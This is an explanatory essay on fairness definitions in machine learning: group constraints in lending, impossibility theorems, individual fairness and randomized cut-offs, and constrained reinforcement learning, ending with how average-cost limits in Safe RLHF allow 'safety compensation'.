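No more repayers in B get loans than before, but 32 more defaulters do. An applicant who scored 64 can also lose the coin toss while one who scored 46 wins it. The lender has achieved equality by making its decisions in B as inaccurate as those in A. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and can reduce it by collecting better data on the group it predicts worst.

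"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated how much profit a lender would lose under each constraint, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 for people in four racial groups. The hypothetical lender made money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. It kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off for everybody, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. "Default" meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan. The paper used this measure partly because it makes the differences between the fairness definitions easier to see, so a real lender should not expect losses of the same size.

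The method needs each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which is a serious obstacle under US rules on lending and job-related tests.

### Training under a penalty that rises

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) instead apply the constraint during training, so the finished model can make decisions without using the applicant's group. For demographic parity, they require each group's selection rate to be within a tolerance c of the rate for all applicants. The lender approves 42% of all applicants, so A's rate is 8 points above the overall rate and B's is 12 points below it.

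In one version of this method, the gap between groups can be up to twice the tolerance the user enters, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets about such tools. With groups of 600 and 400, a tolerance of 5 points allows a gap of up to 8.3 points.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The algorithm gives every limit a penalty weight. At first the weights for "too high" and "too low" cancel out, so the first model is an ordinary one.
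2. It measures each group's selection rate under the new model. The weight on a limit rises if the model breaks it, and the total weight has a cap.
3. It converts the weights into a surcharge or discount on approving people in each group, and trains the next model with those costs.
4. It stops when neither a different model nor different weights would improve the result by more than a small set amount. It keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each decision.

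The surcharges and discounts determine who gains. Suppose a wrong approval and a wrong refusal each cost 1, so that the ordinary model approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. A discount of 0.3 on approvals in B goes with a surcharge of 0.2 on approvals in A, because the totals must balance across 400 people in B and 600 in A. If the model takes group membership as an input, it now applies separate cut-offs, approving people in B whose chance is above 35% and people in A whose chance is above 60%.

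If group membership isn't an input to the model, the model relies on features that are more common in one group than in the other. Among applicants with a combination of features that is 80% B, the average adjustment is a discount of 0.2, and a flexible enough model will approve them above a threshold of 40%, whichever group they belong to. For a combination that is 10% B, the average adjustment is a surcharge of 0.15 and the threshold is 57.5%. A member of B whose features are typical of A therefore faces a stricter standard than before the lender introduced the constraint.

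Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result meets the limits on new cases to within an error that, for most types of model, shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples in the group. Halving the error takes four times as many examples. For equalized odds, the error depends on the number of examples for each combination of group and outcome, and the lender has only 120 repayers in B.

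They compared the method with cut-off adjustment on four data sets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Cut-off adjustment left gaps that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more mistakes than their method did with similarly small gaps. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) has a compatible theoretical result for equalized odds. When all features are available, constrained training generally does better than later adjustment, and never worse. Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting the original score is also optimal if that score is already the best possible. Every method in the 2018 experiments had access to the group at the moment of decision, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose without that information.

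This method does not work for equal precision. It requires fixed denominators, but the denominator of precision is the number of people the model approves, which can change with every new model. The method is still used for the other definitions, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends it to decisions with more than two outcomes.

### What the limit promises, and to whom

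A group constraint limits the total gap between groups, which no check on single decisions can do. The lender follows the cut-off in every decision, yet B has 120 approvals and would have 200 at A's selection rate. A 5-point limit on the gap in selection rates would reduce that shortfall from 80 to at most 20, whatever its cause, and nobody would have to find a faulty decision or a bad motive first.

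The limit does not specify who gets the extra approvals. Raising the ratio of selection rates from 30/50 = 0.6 to the four-fifths rule's 0.8 without changing any decisions in A requires 40 more approvals in B. The ratio reaches 0.8 whether these go to the 40 highest scorers among the 280 people refused in B, to 40 of them drawn at random, or to the 40 with the lowest scores.

Of those 280 people, 24 would repay. Suppose that 8 of the 24 are among the 40 next-highest scorers. A random draw of 40 people would include three or four of the 24 on average, and the 40 lowest scorers might include none.

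Adding equal opportunity as a second constraint can make the choice worse. If the extra approvals go to the next-highest scorers, the lender approves 104 of B's 120 repayers, or 87%, which no longer matches the 80% in A. If they go to the lowest scorers, the figure stays at 80%. A lender that refused to change any decision in A would therefore have to approve the lowest scorers to meet both constraints.

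A model is said to be cherry-picking when it passes over better candidates for worse ones in the same group. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) gives the example of a university that must equalise precision, the share of admitted students who succeed, between men and women. Suppose 80% of its male students succeed, as do 180 of its 200 female students (90%). The university could admit 200 more women, of whom 140 would succeed, bringing the women's rate to 320 out of 400, or 80%. It could also admit 25 women who are certain to drop out, which gives 180 out of 225, also 80%, and requires far less teaching.

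The university in the example does this cynically, but Favier and Calders prove that for many group constraints the best-scoring model may have to cherry-pick, even if nobody intends it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise notes that giving favourable decisions to the "worst" members of one group can be optimal. The risk depends on the constraint. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, with an ordinary measure of accuracy or profit, a separate cut-off for each group is optimal and always favours the higher scorer within a group. Equalized odds often requires cherry-picking, as when the lender's coin toss favoured a score of 46 over one of 64. A rule-writer can prevent the worst cases by adding an instance-level guarantee that the lender never refuses one applicant while approving a lower-scoring applicant from the same group, but equalized odds may then be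 impossible to satisfy.

A limit on the gap also leaves open whether one group gains or the other loses. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of reducing bias on 44 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as credit and income records. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. Earlier studies of image and language models had found that methods closed gaps by lowering performance for the better-off groups without helping the worst-off. When Chen and colleagues applied the best current method only to the disadvantaged group, that group gained and the other lost nothing. The overall selection rate was on average only 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone. Applying a method to one group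 again requires knowing each person's group.

### Why the definitions conflict

A lender might hope to avoid choosing by meeting all the definitions at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why it usually can't, with an identity that holds in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of defaulters the lender approves. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of repayers the lender refuses, so 1 − FNR is the true positive rate.

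The identity follows from counting. In a group of n people, the lender approves n · p · (1 − FNR) repayers. For each of them it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters, which is one for every four repayers when precision is 80%. Dividing the approved defaulters by all the defaulters in the group, n · (1 − p), gives the formula.

The lender has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. In group A, with a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In group B, with a base rate of 0.3, it must be 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086. Any model with the same PPV and FNR in these groups would have the same false positive rates.

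If the lender insists on equal false positive rates and a precision of 80% in both groups, the true positive rates must differ widely. Even if it approved every repayer in B, the false positive rate there would be only 10.7%. To match that rate in A, it could approve only 43% of A's repayers.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates had been equal across the groups, this difference alone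 would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The first, calibration within groups, requires that in each group the share of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score, so 70% of those with a score of 0.7 are positive. The second requires people who turn out positive to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who turn out negative.

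If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of repayers and x that of defaulters. Then p · y + (1 − p) · x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) · (1 − y). If two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 have the same x and y, then x must equal both 1 − y and 0.43 · (1 − y). This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the score is never wrong.

Relaxing all three conditions slightly doesn't avoid the problem either, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that they can nearly hold only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Constraining a single rate is more practical. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) propose keeping the difference in false negative rates between groups within a small tolerance and otherwise minimising errors, weighted by how much harm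 each kind does. Such a rule is feasible, but whoever sets it has to decide openly which mistakes matter most.

### Whether fairness requires any of these definitions

The conflict would matter less if most of the definitions had little to do with fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a fair prediction can violate nearly all of them. In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

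Room 1 has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room 2 has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
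| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Precision | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm fails all four of the lender's definitions. The rates differ because Room 2 has many more close calls than Room 1, and nobody has suffered because of the room they are in. Hedden considers eleven criteria and concludes that ten of them, all but calibration within groups, are not necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence of unfairness.

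Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example is unlike almost every real system. The chance on a coin's label is a fact about that coin, which someone could measure by tossing it many times. Nobody can measure a defendant's chance of reoffending that way, so COMPAS relies on what similar defendants did. The paper argues that judging a person by other people's behaviour fails to treat that person as an individual, and so is wrong unless something justifies it. The justification might require the harm of mistakes to be in proportion across groups, which equalized odds might ensure.

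This reply shows only that equalized odds could be necessary for systems like COMPAS. It also does not clearly answer a variation in Hedden's paper. In that variation, people scored by any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults or reoffending are randomly assigned to rooms. The algorithm's error rates may differ by room, but it is hard to see how anyone has been wronged because of their room, even if the scores rest on other people's data.

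Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects to the usual defence of calibration, which is that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Each applicant belongs to many groups, by race, age, occupation and so on, and a score calibrated for one grouping may be miscalibrated for another. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, since for any other predictor one can define a group made up solely of its mistakes.

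The random rooms show that a gap in error rates isn't necessarily unfair. But a lender can learn much less from them about race or sex, which, as Hedden acknowledges, have been grounds for oppression and influence the features that a model uses. A gap between such groups needs an explanation that can't be found in the rates alone. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics for groups, outcomes and scores. In one, the score uses a mere marker of group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, and in the other it uses income, which directly affects repayment. Any test that uses only those statistics must treat both cases the same, so a regulator who wants to tell them apart has to examine what the model uses and why.

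## Requiring that similar people be treated similarly

A limit on group rates leaves the lender free to choose which members of a group gain from it. Individual fairness instead restricts how the lender treats every pair of applicants, whatever their groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. It needs a similarity metric, a rule that gives each pair of people a distance according to how different they are for the purpose of the decision. If p(x) is applicant x's chance of approval and d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y, the requirement is:

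|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y

The lender must give two people at distance 0 the same chance, but it may treat two people at a distance of 1 or more as differently as it likes.

In Dwork and colleagues' method, the lender keeps its own objective and minimises its expected loss subject to this condition. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. With 1,000 applicants, the condition must hold for 499,500 pairs. The solution covers only those 1,000 people, and extending it to new applicants is a further problem.

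### Why a sharp cut-off fails

Suppose a regulator defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in their credit scores divided by 20. Applicants who score 59 and 61 are then 0.1 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A lender with a cut-off of 60 violates this limit because it always rejects the first and approves the second. Moving the cut-off would create the same violation for applicants just above and below the new one. A lender that does not randomize its decisions can comply only by giving everyone the same answer, unless its applicants' scores happen to have a gap of at least 20 points.

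A lottery solves this. The chance of approval is 0% up to a score of 50, rises evenly to 100% at a score of 70, and stays there. Between 50 and 70, each extra point adds 5 percentage points, the fastest rise the metric allows. Applicants with scores of 59 and 61 now have chances of 45% and 55%, which meets the requirement. But an applicant with a score of 52, whom the lender would have refused, now has a 10% chance of a loan, and one with a score of 68 has a 10% chance of a refusal.

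The number 20 matters as much as the choice of credit scores. If the regulator had divided by 2 instead, the lender could have raised the chance from 0 to 1 between scores of 59 and 61, and hardly anyone would have noticed a difference from the old cut-off.

Some sharp limits also seem worth keeping. Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* cites work by Johnson and Jordan showing that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age. A fixed age is easy to understand and enforce, and a lottery for driving licences among teenagers would be hard to defend.

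### Before and after the draw

The applicants with 59 and 61 have similar chances of a loan, but each either gets one or doesn't. If the lender makes a separate draw for each, they get opposite results with probability 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 50.5%, slightly more than the 50% from tossing a coin for each. The promise therefore covers only their chances before the draw. According to lecture slides from Duke University, a person may still "receive an arbitrarily unfair draw".

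The lender can do better by drawing one random cut-off between 50 and 70 and applying it to everyone, which leaves each applicant's chance of approval the same.

| | Separate draw for each applicant | One random cut-off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 59 and 61 get opposite results | 50.5% of the time | 10% of the time |
| 59 gets a loan and 61 does not | 20.25% of the time | Never |
| 100 applicants who all score 60 | About 50 loans | 100 loans or none |

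Wu, Chen and Liu prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) that a shared random cut-off preserves the original fairness bound, and that no method can preserve it better. They also show that an earlier method, which in effect gives each applicant an independent cut-off, can be almost as unfair as deciding by coin toss. But with a shared cut-off, the lender can't predict how much it will lend (last row of the table). Wu and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which applicants who are close under the metric usually share a cut-off and distant ones usually don't. In the example, applicants at 59 and 61 would then get opposite results at most about 15% of the time.

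Whether equal chances are enough is both a moral and a technical question. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that a lottery respects the claims of everyone involved, including those who lose. This argument is strongest when there isn't enough for everyone with a claim, as with places at an oversubscribed school. It is weaker for loans, because a lender may be able to fund everyone who is likely to repay. The paper also argues that decision-makers who always choose the same candidates cannot learn about the others. This second argument does apply to lenders, who find out whether people repay only if they lend to them.

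One argument against lotteries is that the same person can get different answers on different days. An applicant with a 10% chance who applies ten times, with a new draw each time, has a 65% chance of at least one approval. The lender can prevent this by drawing once per person and keeping the result. The problem of explaining a refusal is harder to solve. An applicant who scores 61 and loses to someone who scores 59 has lost because of the draw, which gives them nothing to correct or contest.

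The number of draws a person faces also matters. Dwork and colleagues' running example is online advertising, where a website decides which credit card offers to show each visitor. Someone who sees hundreds of adverts will get roughly the mix that the chances imply. A mortgage applicant may get only one draw in ten years, so a promise about chances protects them much less.

### When applicants adapt to the rule

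Applicants who know the rule may change their features to meet it, for instance by paying off a debt to raise a credit score. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a fixed cut-off then violates individual fairness in two ways. Suppose a loan is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 5 points, and the cut-off is 60. An applicant who starts at 55 raises the score to 60 and gets the loan. An applicant who starts at 54.9 would need 5.1 points, which is more effort than the loan is worth, so this applicant makes no effort and is refused. Although they started only a tenth of a point apart, the two applicants receive different decisions, and one makes the most effort anyone would make while the other makes none.

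To remedy this, they draw the cut-off from a distribution that doesn't concentrate on any narrow band of scores. A linear program finds the distribution with the fewest errors within that limit. To measure unfairness, they divide the difference between two people's chances by the distance between their features, and report the largest value over all pairs. They measure accuracy by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1.

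On 5,000 applicants simulated from US credit score data, unfairness fell from 4.42 with the best fixed cut-off to 0.10 with the strictest random one, while F1 fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. F1 fell much more on records of 18,692 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. Reducing unfairness from 3.16 to 0.56 lowered F1 from 0.680 to 0.587, and stricter limits lowered F1 further.

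The formulas assume that each person adapts to the cut-off that is drawn. In practice, applicants may have to prepare before the draw, without knowing what score they will need. If the lender announces the cut-off before they prepare, the cliff reappears 5 points below it, so this promise too holds only before the draw.

### What the requirement leaves open

Refusing every applicant satisfies individual fairness, because everyone then has the same chance. A lender has commercial reasons not to do that, but Fleisher gives a second example that is harder to dismiss, in which the designers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Similar people still get similar scores, but everyone is worse off. The lender could do the equivalent by running its lottery between scores of 60 and 80. The chance for an applicant who scores 65 would drop from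 75% to 25%, and the rule would still satisfy individual fairness.

The condition also doesn't specify who should do better. A chance that falls evenly from 1 at a score of 50 to 0 at a score of 70 satisfies it just as well as one that rises at the same rate. Some researchers instead require that a system never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. Fleisher objects that past injustice affects who is qualified, so a rule based on merit would tend to reproduce that injustice.

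Large gaps between groups can also remain. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly between 60 and 70, and group B's are the same scores shifted down by 10 points, to between 50 and 60. Under the rising lottery, each member of B has a chance of approval 0.5 lower than the matching member of A. The average approval rates are 75% for A and 25% for B, even though every pair of applicants is treated as similarly as the metric requires.

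Dwork and colleagues proved that under an individually fair rule, the gap in average approval between the groups can never exceed the earthmover distance between them. This is the smallest average distance that applicants in B would have to move for B's distribution to match A's. The researchers also proved that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair rule produces a gap equal to the earthmover distance. In the example, everyone in B moves 10 points, which is a distance of 0.5, so the lottery produces the largest gap possible.

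The same shift allows only a much smaller gap between the groups when scores are more spread out. Suppose A's scores run evenly from 10 to 100 and B's from 0 to 90. Distances above 1 impose no limit, so they can count as 1. The plan with the smallest average distance moves only the bottom ninth of B, who score below 10, to the range above 90. Each of them moves a distance of 1, which averages 0.11 across B, so the gap can't exceed 11 percentage points. A regulator who knows the two distributions can therefore work out in advance whether individual fairness will keep the gap small.

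A hostile company can treat similar people identically and still drive away most of a minority if the metric separates most of that minority from most other people. In an example from *Fairness Through Awareness*, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and the metric divides everyone into a low-credit cluster and a high-credit one. In a population of 1,000, the low-credit cluster has 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the other 900 people. The company shows everyone in that cluster an advert designed to repel them, and loses 90% of the minority and 10% of everyone else.

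### Who decides who is similar

Any rule can pass if the metric can be chosen freely. To justify its old cut-off, the lender could set the distance between two people to 0 if both are below 60 or both are at 60 or above, and to 1 otherwise. The party that makes the decisions should therefore not choose the metric. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They described justifying the assumption that a metric is available as one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and thought that in practice the metric would be society's best current approximation to the truth.

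Fleisher argues that this makes individual fairness circular as a definition of fairness. One university's model ranks white applicants higher because black students do worse in its racist environment, and another's gives black applicants extra credit because they have had less access to test preparation. Each model can satisfy individual fairness under a metric that counts race as relevant. To accept one metric and reject the other, someone must already have decided which use of race is fair. The objection defeats individual fairness as a definition, but the condition can still be useful to a regulator. Once a metric is settled, the condition applies the same moral judgment to every pair of applicants, including pairs nobody thought about.

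Fleisher's other main objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades, and both scored 1300 on the SAT, a US admissions test. Claire retakes the test and gets 1320, which makes her a slightly better candidate than before, but the committee still can't choose. Fleisher infers that the distance between Bridget and each version of Claire must be almost 0, while the two versions of Claire are clearly further apart from each other. That is impossible for a true metric, because the direct distance between two points can't exceed the length of a detour through a third.

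The inference is questionable. Two candidates can be hard to rank because they are very different, and a metric could place Bridget far from both versions of Claire without contradiction. But a large distance puts little or no limit on how differently the university may treat them, so individual fairness would then give them almost no protection against an arbitrary choice.

### Learning the metric from people's judgments

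Since few people can state a metric, researchers have tried to infer one from simpler judgments. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask experts whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k. The method assumes that a true metric exists, that it is a weighted combination of differences in people's features, and that experts make more mistakes when the choice is close. The probability that an expert picks j is:

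exp(d(i, k)²) / [exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)]

If the squared distances to j and k are 1 and 2, the expert correctly picks j about 73% of the time. The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of the distances from all the answers, then adjusts the weights step by step to make the observed answers as likely as possible. Without the rough estimate, the second stage might settle on a poor solution.

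Olson and colleagues prove that their estimated metric approaches the true one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of people compared. In their experiments, a model trained to be fair under the estimated metric was about as fair under the true one. Ilvento's earlier method needed experts to answer such questions without error and to give numerical values for some distances.

The proof assumes that experts answer a constant share of all possible questions, so the number they must answer grows quickly with the number of people. With 100 people, 1% of the 970,200 possible triplets is about 9,700 questions. With 1,000 people, 1% is about 10 million. The proof also covers only random mistakes. Fleisher points out that people's judgments of similarity have systematic biases, which don't cancel out however many experts take part. If most experts see applicants from one neighbourhood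 as less alike in creditworthiness than they are, the algorithm will converge on a metric with the same bias.

Other approaches need less information about how similar people are. One uses a judge who can recognise an unfair decision without measuring the unfairness, and another asks only whether one person should be treated at least as well as another. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with people connected in a network when similarity is known for only some pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method can ensure fairness for every pair from a sample of distances, because a pair outside the sample could be any distance apart, so it aims for a weaker guarantee.

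A developer can avoid most of the problem by applying only the *Manhart* test, which in effect sets a distance of 0 between two records that differ only in race or sex. The test needs no further metric, but it doesn't protect two applicants who score 59 and 61. Fleisher adds that it rules out any deliberate correction for disadvantage. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), a paper on applicants who imitate their peers, lists recent methods that certify individual fairness in deep neural networks, but a certificate is of little use if its metric is poorly chosen.

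### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

In the earlier example, A's scores lie between 60 and 70 and B's between 50 and 60. If the lender must also approve both groups at the same rate, and a higher score may never reduce anyone's chance of approval, it has to give every applicant the same chance. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that under common conditions the two kinds of fairness are compatible only in trivial cases such as this.

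When a lender adjusts the output of a finished model to equalise its predictions between groups, the adjustment has to depend on the group. Two people from different groups with the same features and the same original prediction then get different results, although the distance between them is 0.

That last step assumes that group membership doesn't count in the metric. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is over such assumptions. If a college believes that one group has to overcome obstacles worth 100 SAT points, it can treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. Each belief about the cause of a gap has a matching version of both kinds of fairness:

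| Belief about why B scores lower | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare raw scores | Require scores to be equally well calibrated in both groups |
| Unjust social structures | Add 10 points to B's scores, then compare | Require equal approval rates |

Dwork and colleagues' theorem confirms this for the example. After the 10-point adjustment, the two groups have identical distributions, so the earthmover distance is 0 and every individually fair rule gives them equal approval rates. An applicant from A who scores 61 and is rejected while one from B with 52 is approved can still object, but they would be objecting to the belief behind the 10 points. Binns is right that choosing between individual and group fairness does not settle that dispute. Lenders have to act before it is settled, and US law restricts adjustments of this kind, whatever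 they are called.

Binns also argues that individual fairness doesn't treat people as individuals. A model gives the same answer to everyone with the same features, however different their circumstances. Assessing each person on their own merits would require someone to consider facts that the model doesn't record.

Dwork and colleagues offer a compromise for cases where a regulator wants equal rates but doesn't trust comparisons between groups. The lender matches each member of B to members of A, minimizing the total distance, and gives them the same chances as the people they match. For example, an applicant from B with a score of 55 would get the same chance as one from A with a score of 65. The similarity requirement still holds for every pair within a group. It can fail across groups, but the distance between matched people limits the average violation. This prevents the lender from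 filling a quota with the weakest members of B, which a limit on group rates alone would allow.

Most methods in practice guarantee less. In their review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues find that the most common approach adds two penalties to the training loss, one for gaps between groups and one for different treatment of similar people. The developer chooses how heavily to weight each penalty, with little guidance from the literature. As with any fixed penalty, the trained model is not guaranteed to reach a stated level of either kind of fairness. Most studies test their methods on the same few data sets, and only 56% of the methods have public code.

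Whether a method improves both kinds of fairness can depend on how it measures similarity. Zuo and Khalili added a limit on the gap in selection rates to their random cut-offs. On the credit data, the gap fell to 5 percentage points, against 11.5 for fixed cut-offs chosen separately for each group, and individual unfairness also fell. F1 dropped from 0.857 to 0.756. But their measure of distance between people includes race, so it treats two applicants with the same credit score and different races as different, and the method may give them different chances. Under a metric that ignored race, the same decisions could look much less fair. Without the added limit, the experiments showed no clear relationship between individual fairness and the gap in selection rates.

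The term "individual fairness" also has weaker meanings. In their paper on criminal justice, Wu and colleagues describe a single risk threshold for all defendants as individually fair, because people with equal scores get equal decisions. Such a threshold fails Dwork and colleagues' definition, because people just above and just below it get opposite decisions. Wu and colleagues also mention a common measure that compares each person's decision with the average decision for their nearest neighbours, then averages the differences over everyone into a single figure. If ten of 1,000 applicants get the opposite decision from all their neighbours, and everyone else gets the same decision as the people around them, that figure is only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

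## Limiting harm on average or in every action

A lender usually makes one decision about each application. An insulin pump makes a long series of decisions, and each dose changes the conditions in which it chooses the next. Researchers usually model such problems as constrained Markov decision processes. At each step, the system observes a state, such as the patient's blood sugar, and takes an action, such as a dose. The action earns a reward, incurs a cost and influences the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal is to find the policy that solves this problem:

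maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ b

Each total covers a whole run, often with less weight on later steps, and b is the limit. A problem can include several costs, each with its own limit. The constraint aggregates over both steps and runs, so low-cost steps can offset a high-cost step within a run, and low-cost runs can offset a high-cost run.

### Why the best policy can include unsafe actions

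Most algorithms for this problem train the system to maximise reward − λ · cost, where the multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the average is below the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a quiet route, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, or a busy one, with a reward of 3 and a cost of +1. Its average cost must be at most zero, and it picks the route with the higher score, which is the reward minus λ times the cost. If λ is 0.5, the busy route scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the quiet one 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the robot always takes the busy route and breaks the limit. If λ is 1.5, the quiet route scores higher, so the robot always takes it and gets a reward of only 1. The best policy within the limit takes each route half the time, which gives an average cost of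 0 and an average reward of 2 but makes half of the trips unsafe.

Mixtures like this are normal. Ray notes in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) that in a finite model with one achievable limit, a best policy needs only a random choice between at most two fixed policies at the start of each run. The multiplier method may not settle on the mixture. In the example, λ keeps crossing 1, and the robot switches routes each time. The limit then holds on average over the rounds of training, but the developer may stop at a round in which the robot always takes the busy route. Wagener, Boots and Cheng add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) that such methods do not guarantee that the policies a system tries while learning are safe.

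*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment at Facebook that measured how often single decisions break a limit set on the average. The paper studies contextual bandits, a simpler kind of problem in which one decision does not affect the next case. The simulated system chose among 100 actions and had to learn each action's reward and safety score from noisy results. A higher safety score was better, and the limit was a percentage of the score that an existing policy achieved. The researchers designed the problem so that the most rewarding action broke the limit.

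One algorithm applied the limit to the running total. It settled on a mixture of actions, and with the looser limits more than 40% of its individual decisions broke the limit. A second algorithm applied the limit to every decision and departed from the existing policy only when compliance was nearly certain. It never broke the limit, but it rarely departed from that policy, so it earned little extra reward. The researchers' own algorithm also applied the limit to every decision, but relied on plausible estimates of safety instead of requiring near-certainty. It broke the limit occasionally, mostly early on, and earned much more than the existing policy, though less than the first algorithm.

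Daulton and colleagues then used their algorithm to choose the quality of video uploads in a service that handles millions a day. Higher-quality uploads take longer, so more of them fail. A limit on the average failure rate could let high-quality uploads become less reliable while low-quality ones stayed the same, so they applied the limit to each upload. If an upload has a 90% chance of success under the existing policy and the tolerance is 2%, the new policy must give it at least an 88.2% chance. In live tests, every version without the limit made uploads less reliable overall, while many versions with it improved both quality and reliability. Any given upload could still fail, because the limit applied only to its chance of success.

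### Safe RLHF and safety compensation

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score works badly for a question such as how to become a serial killer, because the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one.

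Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore used two scores. Their annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned to predict helpfulness. A cost model learned to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The paper first states its requirement as an instance-level guarantee:

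C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y that the model may give

The researchers considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average, which they enforced with a multiplier:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here d is a margin the developer chooses. After three rounds of training, human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful. But the requirement had changed from covering every answer to covering only the average.

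A limit on average harm lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones, even though a very cautious answer to one user does not protect another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the answers have harm scores of −10 and +5, where any score above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes if the average only has to be zero or lower. Adding a margin of 3, which requires an average of −3 or lower, would catch this model but not one with scores of −20 and +5.

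In one experiment, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit.

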